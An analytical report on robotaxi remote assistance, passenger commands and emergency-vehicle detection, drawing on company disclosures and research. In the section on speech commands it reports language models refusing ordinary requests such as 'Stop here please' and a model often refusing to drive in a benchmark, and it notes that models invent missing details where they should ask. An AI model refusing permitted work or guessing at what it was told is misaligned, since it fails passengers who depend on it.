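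(0.5 × 0.02) / (0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.98) = 2%.

That may still be too high for driving past children. If the vehicle had estimated a 90% chance that the signals were active, the same "no" would leave about a 16% chance that they were. A vehicle that combined the answer with its own estimate would then stay stopped and ask someone else.

Companies also keep records of remote assistance. Aurora starts recording when a specialist opens the assistance tool, and links the session to the specialist's user identity. May Mobility puts every proposal in the vehicle's log and records its assistants' screens, but doesn't keep the raw data streamed to them after the session, which could make it hard to establish later what an assistant was able to see. The EU's list of recorded events includes the ADS's requests to the remote operator and the operator's inputs, but has no separate item for passengers'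 stop requests. If a passenger and the operator disagree, the log might therefore include the operator's inputs but not the passenger's request.

### What the companies disclosed

*Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) compares the companies' replies. The companies differ most in where their remote staff work and whether those staff can move a vehicle.

| Company | Where remote staff work | Usual shift | Can staff move a vehicle directly? |
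|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | 12 hours | No |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 7 hours 45 minutes | No |
| Motional | Nevada | Not given | No |
| Nuro | United States | Not given | No |
| Tesla | Texas and California | 7.5 hours of active work, plus breaks | Yes, at up to 10 mph (16 km/h) |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | About 9 hours | Can prompt a stopped vehicle to creep at 2 mph (3 km/h); used only in training |
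| Zoox | United States | Not given | No |

Tesla's staff may take control only as a last resort, when the vehicle is moving at 2 mph or less. This is remote driving under California's definition, although Tesla was describing a service in Texas. Tesla sensibly reasons that a vehicle stuck in a bad place might otherwise have to wait for a first responder or a Tesla employee.

Waymo's creeping tool is harder to classify. It lets specially trained staff prompt a stopped vehicle to move off a high-speed road and onto the shoulder, using fixed steering angles. Waymo says that nobody can drive its vehicles remotely. "Prompt" seems a fair word if the ADS still detects obstacles and can keep the vehicle stopped, but a person who chooses the steering angle and when to move is doing something close to "part" of the driving task.

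Training also varies. Motional's programme takes about 60 days and includes classroom teaching, closed-course practice and supervised work. May Mobility starts with a "multi-day bootcamp", followed by simulations, certification and supervised practice with real vehicles. Waymo certifies assistants separately for each type of request and retrains them every six months. May Mobility gives its staff a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts, but they also get breaks and can report fatigue without penalty.

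About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines, where they hold local driving licences and are trained in the road rules of the places they serve. Markey's staff consider this a serious risk and think remote staff should generally hold American licences. Knowing the local rules matters in situations such as those involving school buses, but the assistant who gave the wrong answer in Austin was working in Michigan, so that incident is poor evidence against overseas staff. Waymo reserves collisions and other complex emergencies for a team in the United States. For example, the NTSB found that after a Waymo hit a student in Santa Monica, an assistant in Michigan called 911 and later directed the vehicle to the kerb.

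None of the seven companies would disclose how often staff help their vehicles. Motional said instead that unusual static obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%. This shows that the mix of problems changed, but the total could have risen or fallen.

Waymo's staffing figures at least limit how much remote help each ride could have received. *Advice, not control* (Waymo, 2026) reports that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for 3,000 vehicles giving more than 400,000 rides a week. That comes to 11,760 hours of staff time a week, or at most about 106 seconds per ride. With one assistant for about every 43 vehicles, they can't be secretly driving the fleet. They could still be answering several ten-second questions on every ride, so the figures don't justify the companies' silence.

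In a letter dated 31 March 2026, Markey (2026) asked NHTSA to investigate, but accepted that remote assistance isn't inherently unsafe and may be an important backup. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) also promised a bill covering the location and qualifications of remote staff, communication delays and reporting. Disclosing how often staff help seems the easiest of these demands to justify, because regulators can't tell whether a company has enough assistants without knowing how many requests they receive.

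### Delay and lost connections

Latency is the time information takes to travel between the vehicle and the remote worker. The distance a vehicle covers in that time is its speed multiplied by the latency. The table uses one-way latencies that the companies gave Markey's office.

| One-way delay | Distance at 50 km/h | Distance at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, US centres: 150 ms (median) | 2.1 m | 4.2 m |
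| Nuro: 200 ms | 2.8 m | 5.6 m |
| Waymo, Philippines: 250 ms (median) | 3.5 m | 6.9 m |
| Motional, vehicle to staff: 300 ms | 4.2 m | 8.3 m |
| Zoox, worst case: 333 ms | 4.6 m | 9.3 m |
| May Mobility, worst case: 500 ms | 6.9 m | 13.9 m |

Aurora and Tesla gave no figures for latency. The omission matters more for Tesla, because its staff can drive the vehicle remotely. A remote driver sees a delayed picture, and steering or braking commands then take time to reach the vehicle. If each delay were 300 ms, a Tesla moving at 10 mph would travel about 2.7 metres before it responded, on top of the distance covered during the driver's own reaction time. The low speed limit is therefore an important protection. Tesla also checks connection quality before accepting commands.

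Markey's staff cite research suggesting that a delay of 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous, but they acknowledge that nobody has established an equivalent figure for remote assistance. The comparison probably makes the delays sound worse than they are, because most requests for advice come from vehicles that are stationary, moving slowly or able to carry on driving by themselves. Using a centre in the Philippines instead of an American one adds a tenth of a second each way to Waymo's exchanges, which take "a matter of seconds" in total because a person has to look and think.

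That thinking time can make advice out of date, one of the concerns in the February letter from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. A cyclist riding at 20 km/h covers about 28 metres in five seconds. Even on a perfect connection, a path that an assistant correctly judged to be clear could be blocked by the time the vehicle moves. A last-moment check by the vehicle itself protects against this better than a faster network does. California requires companies to report average and maximum delays in their safety case and to describe how they tested that operations can cope with them, which seems more useful than setting one limit for every kind of help.

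If the connection fails completely, the companies' vehicles are designed to stop. Aurora's truck would pull safely off the freeway if nobody answered, and a Waymo can keep driving until it finds an appropriate place to pull over. German law also requires a minimal risk condition when the radio link breaks. Markey's staff take such designs as a sign that the vehicles depend on remote help. A vehicle may need that help to continue a trip, but this doesn't mean it needs help to avoid a crash. A vehicle waiting safely for an answer can still block other traffic.

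### When hundreds of vehicles need help at once

On 20 December 2025 a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out. Waymo's vehicles treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and wait for the answer. Waymo (2026) described what followed in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services.

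The vehicles coped for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, the number of requests rose well above normal and answers slowed. Some vehicles stayed at dark junctions, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5.55 pm and sped up its efforts to park the vehicles or return them to the depot.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymos were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and counted as needing outside help, for a total of at least 53 hours. Waymo notes that some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. In more than 96% of the stops, the vehicle eventually drove on by itself. Staff or others had to retrieve it in the rest, fewer than 64 cases.

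Remote assistance is cheap because vehicles usually need it at different times, and a blackout removes that advantage. Imagine 800 vehicles that each drive for four minutes between requests, and 70 assistants who take 30 seconds per answer. The staff can answer 140 requests a minute, so each vehicle gets an answer every 5.7 minutes and spends about 1.7 of those minutes stopped. If the answers take a minute each, perhaps because dark junctions are hard to judge on camera, each vehicle gets one every 11.4 minutes and spends 7.4 of them stopped. Doubling the time per answer has more than quadrupled the wait. (The 70 is Waymo's worldwide figure from two months later, and the other inputs are invented.)

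Waymo has since added an alert for surges in requests about dead signals. Staff can also mark a whole region as blacked out, which gives the vehicles more context and reduces the number of requests. The regional marking is the better fix because one decision replaces hundreds of answers. But somebody has to foresee each kind of surge, and the next one might come from a flood or a failed mobile network.

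Waymo told the commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issue to address in the rulemaking. That's hard to accept when nearly an hour passed between the surge and the suspension of service. A regulator could at least ask each company how many simultaneous requests it can handle and what its vehicles do when requests exceed that number.

The blackout also shows that if a vehicle needs approval from remote staff before it moves, they can keep it stopped just by not answering its request. Passengers can't order the car through the junction themselves. Waymo advises riders in a stuck vehicle to stay seated with their belts on, but lets them get out if they choose.

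### Turning an ADS off from a distance

Remote termination affects the whole vehicle and possibly the whole fleet. UN drafters were still arguing over the wording a few months before the June 2026 vote. GlobalAutoRegs lists a 4 December 2025 proposal from SAE, the engineering standards body, to clarify the provision, and a revised Australian proposal dated 22 December.

A driverless vehicle has nobody to take over if someone switches off its automated driving system (ADS) in traffic, so a safe form of termination has to let the ADS stop the vehicle first. The General Motors patent *Remote interrogation and override for automated driving system* (Green, 2017) describes this approach. An outsider, such as a manufacturer, police officer or ambulance crew, sends an override request, and the ADS responds with a minimal risk manoeuvre. In some versions, the vehicle first checks that the sender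 is authorised. The sender's device logs the model of ADS so that another device can stop other vehicles that use the same model.

The case for a power to stop vehicles remotely is strongest when one fault affects every vehicle. Waymo's fleet drives 4 million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles in an average hour. If a software fault caused a serious crash once in every million miles, waiting an hour would lead to about 0.02 crashes on average, so it would make sense to let vehicles finish their trips and then withdraw them. If the fault caused a serious crash every thousand miles, the same wait would lead to about 24, and the company should stop the fleet immediately, even if that blocks roads. A rule that allowed only immediate stops would work badly for the milder fault.

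The power to stop a fleet is also attractive to an attacker. According to MLex's *US Senator Markey probes autonomous vehicle companies about remote operators* (2026), Markey warned in February that hostile actors might physically seize an overseas centre and gain "driver-like control of thousands of vehicles". If staff can only advise, an intruder should gain much less control than that, but could still cause dangerous manoeuvres with false answers or halt traffic across a city with a false stop command. Companies use encryption and multi-factor login to keep intruders out. A fleet-wide stop should probably also require approval from two people, provided they can act quickly.

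Some governments want to control where remote operation takes place. The National Transport Commission's *Remote operation of vehicles with an ADS*, an Australian consultation paper, proposed that it take place within Australia. The paper also proposed a safety duty for the company behind the automated driving system (ADS) and a supporting duty for remote operators. Keeping the work in the country makes it easier to inspect control centres and prosecute offences, but it doesn't prevent break-ins or power cuts.

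### When an occupant and a remote assistant disagree

California's definitions give passengers no role in operating the vehicle and allow a remote assistant to set it new goals. Neither these definitions nor the EU's cover what happens if a passenger objects. The French paper ranks a remote instruction above the ADS's own action, but this doesn't establish that it also outranks an occupant's instruction. In Germany, the supervisor must contact the occupants when the vehicle enters a minimal risk condition, but that duty doesn't determine whose judgement prevails.

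The EU's rule on restarting after a minimal risk manoeuvre could settle a dispute between the remote operator and an attendant on board, perhaps unintentionally. Read literally, the rule allows the vehicle to restart once the remote operator confirms that the cause of the stop has gone, even if the attendant can still smell smoke.

Smoke is one reason an occupant should be able to refuse a remote instruction. People on board can also catch a mistaken or malicious instruction without relying on a data link. An attendant in the Austin vehicle might have seen the stop arms and refused to pass the bus.

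Suppose, using invented numbers, that 2% of remote staff's approvals are wrong, and that a trained attendant catches 80% of those mistakes but also refuses 5% of the good approvals. In 1,000 approvals, the attendant would catch 16 mistakes and cause 49 needless waits. About three short waits for each mistake caught seem worthwhile beside a school bus, but not in a motorway lane. An ordinary passenger would catch fewer mistakes, because most passengers aren't watching the road.

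Security can also be a reason not to let occupants refuse a remote stop, since a thief or kidnapper on board could use that right to keep the vehicle moving. Remote staff may know about dangers the occupants can't detect, such as a software fault or a flooded road round the next bend. A passenger who overruled a stop ordered because of such a danger would unknowingly put other people at risk.

It therefore makes more sense to let an occupant refuse an instruction to move than an instruction to stop. The vehicle may still have to override that refusal, for example if it is blocking an ambulance. But passengers who refuse to move usually object to being carried along, so if it is safe outside, the vehicle can let them out and then move without them. Tesla's staff can lock the doors remotely, but a remote lock shouldn't prevent an occupant from leaving a stationary vehicle.

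## Commands the vehicle cannot be sure it understood

A passenger can refuse a remote instruction by shouting "don't go" only if the vehicle understands the words. Cabin microphones also pick up the radio and other passengers, and people leave out details that a taxi driver would fill in. The vehicle can act on its best guess, ask for clarification, or ignore the words. The best choice depends mainly on how likely it is that someone urgently needs to stop and how dangerous a needless stop would be.

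### How a command can be unclear

| Problem | Example | A sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Misheard speech | The software turns "don't stop here" into "stop here" | Repeat the instruction back, unless the delay could hurt someone |
| Missing detail | "Stop here", beside a bus stop, a driveway and a free space | Choose the nearest safe place and announce it |
| Uncertain reference | "Park behind that car", with four cars in view | Ask which one, or mark one on the screen |
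| Uncertain urgency | "Can we stop?", from someone who may be ill or just hungry | Head for a stopping place while asking |
| Accidental press | A bag leans on the stop button | Announce the stop and check that somebody meant it |
| Impossible or illegal as worded | "Stop on the crossing" | Offer the nearest legal equivalent |
| Withdrawn or contradicted | "Left here. No, straight on" | Follow the later instruction if the turn hasn't begun |

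The command "stop on the crossing" is clear, so the vehicle only has to guess what alternative the speaker would accept, and stopping just past the crossing will nearly always do. Other commands can be unclear in several ways at once. If someone shouts "Stop by the red car!", the vehicle may have misheard a word, there may be no red car, and the speaker may be about to faint.

The vehicle can also be unsure how to interpret a driver's touch on the steering wheel or a police officer's hand signals. Clear commands that conflict are a separate problem, because asking people to repeat them won't resolve the conflict.

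### From speech to a driving goal

A typical system would handle "stop behind that white van" in five steps:

1. Speech recognition turns the sound into text.
2. Language interpretation turns the text into an intention, which here is to stop at a place next to a particular object.
3. Grounding matches "that white van" to one of the objects the cameras have detected.
4. A feasibility and safety check works out whether the vehicle can reach the place, whether it may stop there, and whether the car behind has room to brake.
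5. The vehicle acts, asks a question or declines.

Cui and colleagues tested Talk2Drive, an early system of this kind, in field experiments. *LLM4AD* (2024) explains that its language model writes short programs that change settings such as the target speed, while ordinary driving software does the rest, including the steering. In the field tests, people took over from the car at least 56% less often than with the baseline system. This is good evidence that the car drove more as people liked, but we can infer little from it about how the car would handle a garbled shout.

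In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) tested Talk2Drive's software on live speech. They spoke 30 commands into a laptop for each of four language models. The average word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken, was between 9% and 17%.

More worryingly, the software sometimes acted even after speech recognition had failed. In one run, the recogniser returned nothing for "Slow down and move to the right lane", and the software issued a command to change lanes to the left. In another, the recogniser transcribed an English sentence as Welsh, and the software still selected an action. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, responded to "Stop here please" with a message that it could not assist with that request.

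Thirty commands are too few to show how often such failures happen, and all four models were out of date by late 2026. But newer models can refuse too. *DrivingBench* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra often refused to drive a real Toyota Corolla while the test was being developed. Acting on an empty transcript is a fault in the surrounding software. A better language model may not fix it, but a simple check that the transcript contains words would.

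Delay is also a problem. The process took 3.1 seconds on average with GPT-5.2, and the slowest response in the study, from Gemini 3 Flash Preview, took 105 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels 43 metres in 3.1 seconds, so the place the passenger meant by "here" is by then well behind it. The software therefore needs to record where the vehicle was when the passenger spoke, and then look for the nearest safe place ahead.

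In *Jev with Foresight*, Qu, Chen and Labi (2026) cut the time needed to interpret a command to about 0.13 seconds. Their system, Jev-AD, uses a model that assigns probabilities to a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. It refuses a command if it estimates at least an 80% chance that the passenger is asking for something harmful or illegal, and holds the command for clarification if the chance is between 20% and 80%. It ignores remarks that are at least 50% likely to be unrelated to driving, and carries out all other commands. In a test on 138 commands in English and Chinese, it blocked all 23 unsafe ones and none of the 105 safe ones. It held "Stay glued to the bumper of the car ahead so nobody cuts in" for clarification, which seems right, since the passenger may only want to keep their place in the queue.

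Jev-AD checks the safety of each manoeuvre it could make by predicting how nearby vehicles would move over the following two seconds. When a passenger asked to move left while a car was approaching in that lane, the system waited 1.5 seconds before moving. In a simulated motorway merge, these predictions cut collisions from 26.0% of runs to 2.4%, and the car did what the passenger wanted in 93% of trials.

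The quality of the prediction particularly affected stop requests. A cruder version assumed that the car behind would keep its speed, so it often classed braking as dangerous and stopped for only 90 of 100 requests. The full version stopped for all 100. A safety check can therefore block a stop that a passenger needs. These results come from a simulation with perfect information about the surroundings, and a 2.4% collision rate would be far too high on a real road.

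### Matching words to the street

Matching a command to the right object is hard because streets are full of similar things. *Talk2Car* (Deruyttere, Vandenhende and colleagues, 2019) presents 11,959 written commands for street scenes from Boston and Singapore. On average, an image contained about four objects of the type the command referred to. The best model then available identified the right one 50.5% of the time. Another model scored 38.7% with the commands and 40.4% when the researchers blanked them out, so it apparently relied on where target objects tend to be.

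Speakers also make mistakes. One command in the collection refers to "my mum, on the right" when she is on the left. A system that took the words literally would look on the wrong side of the street, while a human driver would probably notice the only woman waving.

*Think Before You Drive* (Liao, Shen and colleagues, 2025) has since raised the score on the same commands to 76.6%, using a system that also predicts how the scene will change. The system scored 75.3% on a separate set of deliberately ambiguous commands. The general-purpose models tested in the paper scored 42% to 61%, but these were fairly small, and the best models of late 2026 may do better. Even at 76.6%, a vehicle would pick the wrong object about once in every four commands, which is too often to act without confirmation.

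These tests also assume that the object exists. *GENNAV* (Katsumata, Iioka and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption and includes instructions such as "park left of the red car" when there is no red car, as well as ones that fit several places. Its system predicted whether a matching place existed with 75% accuracy, against 88% for people. Accuracy fell to 67.5% on new footage from four cars in five urban areas. When told to stop to the right of "the pedestrian on the left side", the system correctly marked a place beside each of two pedestrians. Grounding cannot narrow the choice further, so the vehicle needs to ask which place was meant. The human score suggests that a taxi driver would sometimes have to ask as well.

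### Reacting to words without obeying them

Some newer driving models produce a path directly from camera images and the passenger's words, without first interpreting the instruction in a separate step. This makes it harder to check whether the model understood the instruction, because no intermediate output shows how it was interpreted.

Roy, Tandon and colleagues (2026) tested four such models in *doPlan*. They showed people recorded drives and asked what they would have told a taxi driver. This produced 5,154 instructions, about 84% of which referred to something in the scene. Each model then planned five seconds of driving with the right instruction, an unrelated one, one that asked for something different (often with left and right swapped), or none. The right instruction gave paths about as far from the human driver's as the wrong ones did. For one model, Alpamayo 2.0, the average distance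 from the human driver's path was 1.45 metres with no instruction, 1.83 metres with the right one and 1.82 metres with an unrelated one.

This result is weaker evidence against the model than it seems, because most of the manoeuvres were not due yet. Among instructions that the researchers could match to a later manoeuvre, the median wait was 24.6 seconds, so a good driver might have done nothing for the first five. For turns that began within five seconds, which make a fairer comparison, Alpamayo 2.0 moved towards the requested side 49.3% of the time with the instruction and 48.0% without it. These figures are rough because they cover only about 27 turns, but they give no sign that the model was obeying.

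Short commands may be the hardest for these models. *Natural Language Instructions for Scene-Responsive Human-in-the-Loop Motion Planning in Autonomous Driving* (Martinez-Sanchez, Roy and Greer, 2026) tested a model called OpenEMMA on 849 scenes. With extreme failures excluded, instructions of up to four words increased the average path error from 3.00 to 3.32 metres, while instructions of nine to twelve words reduced it slightly. The differences are small, and a path can differ from the human driver's and still follow the instruction. Still, a frightened passenger is much more likely to say "stop here" than to give a longer, more detailed instruction.

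If the passenger speaks again before the vehicle has carried out a delayed instruction, the vehicle must work out whether that instruction still applies. Roy and colleagues suggest treating each part of an instruction as pending, active, completed or invalidated. Jev-AD uses a simpler rule in which any new command replaces the old one. This works for "left, no, straight on", but if someone says "move into the left lane" and then "gently, please", the second remark could cancel the first. In *Conditional Driving from Natural Language Instructions* (2019), the car finished its current manoeuvre before following a new command. That is sensible halfway through a turn, but not if the passenger says "stop" because a child has opened a door.

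### When to act, ask or ignore

Suppose the vehicle picks up something that might be a request for an emergency stop. Let p be the chance that it is one. Using invented costs for a city street, a needless stop costs 1 and ignoring a real request costs 20. Asking costs 0.1 for the bother, plus 4 for the delay if the request is real. The average costs are:

- stop: 1 − p
- ignore: 20p
- ask: 0.1 + 4p

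Asking is better than ignoring when 0.1 + 4p < 20p, or p is above about 0.6%. Stopping is better than asking when 1 − p < 0.1 + 4p, or p is above 18%. The vehicle should therefore ignore the sound when p is below 0.6%, stop when p is above 18%, and ask in between. It should stop even when the passenger probably didn't want it to, because a needless stop does much less harm than a missed emergency.

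The upper threshold depends heavily on where the vehicle is. The table changes only the cost of a needless stop.

| Place | Cost of a needless stop | Ignore | Ask | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty kerb | 0.2 | Below 0.6% | 0.6% to 2.4% | Above 2.4% |
| City street | 1 | Below 0.6% | 0.6% to 18% | Above 18% |
| Motorway lane | 10 | Below 0.6% | 0.6% to 71% | Above 71% |

On a motorway, the vehicle should ask before acting in most cases of doubt. The lower threshold, which separates ignoring a command from asking about it, stays the same because neither choice involves a needless stop.

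The vehicle can also slow down and head for a stopping place while it asks, which makes the delay matter less. Suppose this cuts the penalty for delay from 4 to 1 and adds no other penalty. On a city street, asking would then be the best choice up to 45%. The vehicle could also announce "I'm pulling over" and continue unless somebody objects, which avoids waiting for an answer.

Under this rule, a vehicle should not always ask for confirmation. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (Braoui, Bouali and Farhi, 2026) describes a simulated taxi that responds to each request with "You want me to [action], is this correct?" and waits for confirmation. The system classified 32 of 33 requests correctly and mistook the other, a request to stop, for a request to drive more carefully. The question would give the passenger a chance to correct that error. But if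 the vehicle already estimates a 95% probability that someone needs an emergency stop, the figures above give an expected loss of 3.9 for asking and 0.05 for stopping.

By the same reasoning, Jev-AD seems to ignore remarks too readily. It ignores a remark that is 60% likely to be unrelated to driving. If even a tenth of the other 40% were emergencies, p would be 4% and the vehicle should ask.

Research on other assistants supports the general approach. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), software decides whether to ask or act by weighing the value of an answer against the drawbacks of asking. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) describes how people make the same choice in terms of the regret they expect. Neither paper covers driving, where the delay caused by a question can be its biggest drawback.

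Silence is also evidence. Suppose p is 10% and the vehicle asks "Do you need to stop now?" Half of the people in real trouble can't answer, but only 5% of the others fail to. After a silence, the chance of a real emergency is

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 53%.

On a city street, the vehicle should then stop. In a motorway lane, 53% is below the 71% threshold for stopping, but that threshold assumes the passenger can answer. If asking again would be pointless, the vehicle can only stop or ignore the command, and stopping is better above 33%, so it should stop there too. A system that treated silence as "no" would keep driving even if the passenger were unconscious.

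### Where the calculation can go wrong

The rule needs well-calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 5% of the commands a model rates at 5% turn out to be real requests. If the model rates a group of commands at 0.5% when 5% are real, the vehicle would ignore them, with an average loss of 1.0, when asking would have meant a loss of 0.3.

Jev-AD separated unsafe commands from safe ones perfectly, but a model can rank commands in the right order and still give them all the wrong probabilities. A model with a perfect score on 23 unsafe commands could also still miss up to about 12% of unsafe commands in the long run, at the usual 95% confidence level. To check a threshold of 0.6%, a company would need thousands of realistic recordings, and real emergencies are rare enough that it would probably have to stage many of them.

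Any threshold also produces some arbitrary results. *CLARA* (2023), which sorts instructions to robots into clear, ambiguous and impossible, describes a cooking robot that was told to "cook something delicious". The uncertainty score was 1.22, just below the cut-off of 1.24, so the system treated the order as clear. A vehicle would be safer if its response changed gradually near the cut-off, for example if it slowed down a little.

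Language models often ask too few clarifying questions. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites one study that found this in ten models, and another in which models tended to make up missing details when they should have asked. A robotaxi that guessed instead of asking could respond to "drop me at the entrance" by driving to the wrong side of a hospital.

But asking too often also causes problems. A parent who says "stop it!" to a child in the back seat won't enjoy being questioned by the car each time. If the bother of a question is set at 0.5, the vehicle should ask only between about 3% and 10% on a city street, and if it is above about 0.76, the vehicle should never ask. People who face constant questions may also start saying "no" without listening, which makes their answers less informative. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) recommends asking selectively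 for similar reasons. Its method improved success rates by 3.7% on average while adding only 0.3 steps per task, so a few well-chosen questions can be enough.

### Buttons compared with speech

A stop button avoids most of these problems. It has only one meaning, so the vehicle doesn't have to recognise words, interpret them or match them to objects. It works in a noisy cabin, and for passengers who can't speak or are too frightened to form a sentence. With a clear symbol, it also works for tourists who don't know the local language.

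The main weakness of an emergency stop button is accidental presses, so a press is clear evidence of what the passenger wants only if the button is hard to press by mistake. Suppose that passengers need an emergency stop on one trip in 10,000, and that someone leans on an exposed button on one trip in 1,000. Then only 1 press in 11 is real, and by the rule above, the vehicle should stop at an empty kerb but ask first on a city street. If a cover reduces accidental presses to one trip in 20,000, two presses in three are real, and the vehicle should stop on the street at once.

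Some passengers can't lift a cover, and others can't reach a button. For them, speech may be the only way to stop the vehicle. But speech recognisers tend to make more mistakes with strong accents and with speech affected by a stroke or cerebral palsy, so voice control may work least well for the people who most need it. A large button held down for a second might suit more people than one with a cover, and a wheelchair user could bring a switch that connects to the car.

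Passengers who speak another language could use voice control if the vehicle recognised "stop" and "help" in many languages. Recognising these words is much easier than understanding whole sentences, but each added word makes ordinary conversation more likely to trigger a false alarm. Jev-AD's results in Chinese are encouraging, but they include only three unsafe commands.

When a vehicle is unsure of a command, it should both speak and display its question, such as "Do you need to stop now?", and accept either a spoken answer or a button press. A deaf passenger won't hear a spoken question and a blind passenger won't see one on a screen, so a vehicle that asks in only one form could mistake their silence for a sign of an emergency.

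Speech can convey details that a button can't, such as that a passenger has stopped breathing, that the danger is outside and the doors should stay shut, or that the right entrance is round the corner. A good design would therefore let anyone start a stop with a button, and would gather the details by speech while the vehicle slows down. A spoken command should also be able to start a stop, for passengers who can't press anything, but no passenger should have to rely on speech.

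## Recognising emergency vehicles and giving way

A driverless vehicle can't ask an ambulance crew to clarify what it should do, as it can with a passenger. The crew sounds a siren and expects traffic ahead to work out how to respond within seconds, though the ambulance may be on a street outside the view of the vehicle's cameras.

Traffic law leaves much about how to give way unspecified. Under Article 34 of the 1968 road-traffic convention, road users who notice the lights and siren of a priority vehicle must leave it room to pass and, if necessary, stop. California's Vehicle Code more specifically requires drivers to pull over to the right-hand edge of the road, clear of any junction, and wait there until the vehicle has passed. Article 53 of China's traffic safety law requires other vehicles and pedestrians to yield to vehicles on emergency duty. *DriveCombo* (2026), a set of test questions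 for driving models, includes one on this duty. All of these laws are meant to clear a path, which a vehicle can sometimes do by stopping, but stopping in the wrong place can block the emergency vehicle.

An ADS has to detect the siren or lights, locate the vehicle, judge whether it is responding to a call and where it is heading, choose how to get out of its way, and decide when to drive on. Researchers have measured the first two steps fairly well, but much of the trouble on real streets seems to come from the later ones.

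### Hearing the siren

Microphones are most useful when a building or a lorry hides an ambulance. For *Emergency Vehicles Audio Detection and Localization in Autonomous Driving* (2021), Sun, Liu and colleagues fitted two cheap four-channel microphones to the roof of a self-driving car at a Baidu company. They recorded 20 hours of city driving with a siren sounding on another car and 10 hours without one. Their software analysed half a second of sound at a time and caught 99.2% of sirens between 10 and 50 metres away. They discarded recordings from beyond 100 metres because the siren was hardly audible. An ambulance at 60 km/h covers 100 metres in six seconds, so a stationary vehicle with this system would have about six seconds' warning at best.

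Locating a siren is harder than detecting it. Sound from one side reaches the nearest microphone first, and software can calculate the siren's direction from the delay. For microphones 1.7 metres apart, the delay is at most five thousandths of a second. In the 10 to 50 metre range, the median error in direction was 9.6 degrees and the mean was 19.2, so some estimates must have been far off. At 40 metres, an error of 9.6 degrees is about 7 metres to one side, or two lanes. The median error in distance was 9.3 metres. These figures come from separate models for each task. A single model that handled detection, direction and distance together detected sirens with about 89% accuracy, compared with 94.4% for the model that only did detection.

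A newer system estimates direction more accurately, though it was tested in easier conditions. Banchero, Vacalebri-Lloret and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Road Safety with AI-Powered System for Effective Detection and Localization*, put a microphone in a windproof housing at each corner of a car and tested it in a car park, with a megaphone as the siren. The system missed no sirens, 92% of its alarms were correct, and its average direction error was 10.3 degrees. To estimate distance, it compares the siren's higher and lower harmonics, because the higher ones fade faster as sound travels. It put the siren in the right distance band (under 20 metres, 20 to 50, or beyond 50) 82% of the time. It was less reliable at detecting when a siren passed close by, missing about 23% of those moments in a set of only 31 recordings.

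The 92% comes from recordings full of sirens, but sirens are rare on an ordinary street. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a siren is audible 1% of the time, and the software detects every siren but also raises a false alarm in 1% of the remaining seconds. About half of its alarms would then be false. A robotaxi that pulled over for each of them would be a nuisance, so designers have a reason to make it wait for a second sign, which uses up some of the six seconds.

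### Seeing the lights

Emergency crews sometimes drive with lights and no siren, especially at night. In *A 360° Multi-camera System for Blue Emergency Light Detection*, Vacalebri-Lloret, Banchero and colleagues (2026) fitted a car with four fisheye cameras that together cover every direction, and trained software to find blue lights that are switched on. The table shows the share of video frames in which the software found the light while both cars were stationary. The last column gives the time an ambulance at 60 km/h would take to cover the distance.

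| Distance | Found by day | Found at night | Time to arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 100% | 100% | 1.2 s |
| 30 m | 98.3% | 100% | 1.8 s |
| 40 m | 63.4% | 99.2% | 2.4 s |
| 50 m | 22.9% | 93.1% | 3.0 s |
| 60 m | 6.4% | 59.3% | 3.6 s |
| 70 m | 0% | 31.2% | 4.2 s |

By day, this system would give a stationary car about two seconds' reliable warning. The warning would probably be longer in practice, because the test used a small, weak light of the kind found on unmarked police cars. California's duty to yield applies to vehicles with a far more visible light, a red lamp that can be seen from 1,000 feet (about 300 metres).

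Vacalebri-Lloret and colleagues argue that detecting the light in a few frames is enough to trigger an alert. If the software checked ten frames a second and each had an independent 22.9% chance of success, it would detect the light at 50 metres within one second 93% of the time. But successive frames of a distant light look much alike, so the true figure is likely to be lower. Acting on a single frame also causes more false alarms. The images used to train and test the software all featured emergency vehicles, so they can't be used to measure how often it would mistake a blue shop sign for an emergency light.

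Cameras are much better than microphones at locating an emergency vehicle. The average direction error at 40 metres was about 2.5 degrees, or less than 2 metres to one side, which is usually accurate enough to tell which lane the vehicle is in.

Flashing lights can also make a vehicle harder for software to detect. Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *PaniCar*, filmed a white Honda through the front camera of a Tesla Model 3, with emergency lights on the Honda's roof first off and then on. They ran the footage through standard object detectors, which give each object a confidence score. With the lights off, the scores for "car" stayed above 0.9. With them on, the scores rose and fell with the flashes, most severely in the dark, and dropped below 0.4 in three of the detectors, low enough for a driving system to discard the object.

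Feldman and colleagues were looking for a technical cause of 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles. NHTSA began investigating them in 2021. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen the checks on driver attention, and in April 2024 NHTSA opened a second inquiry into whether that remedy worked. Feldman and colleagues had no access to Tesla's own detectors, so their explanation that flashing lights dazzle the cameras is plausible but unproven, and distracted drivers were a primary cause. Autopilot is driver assistance, which leaves the driver responsible for noticing a fire engine. The crashes are therefore poor evidence about robotaxis, most of which also have laser scanners or radar that flashing lights don't dazzle in the same way. They do show that a vehicle can fail to recognise an emergency vehicle directly ahead, even when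 its lights are flashing.

### Combining sensors and adding radio

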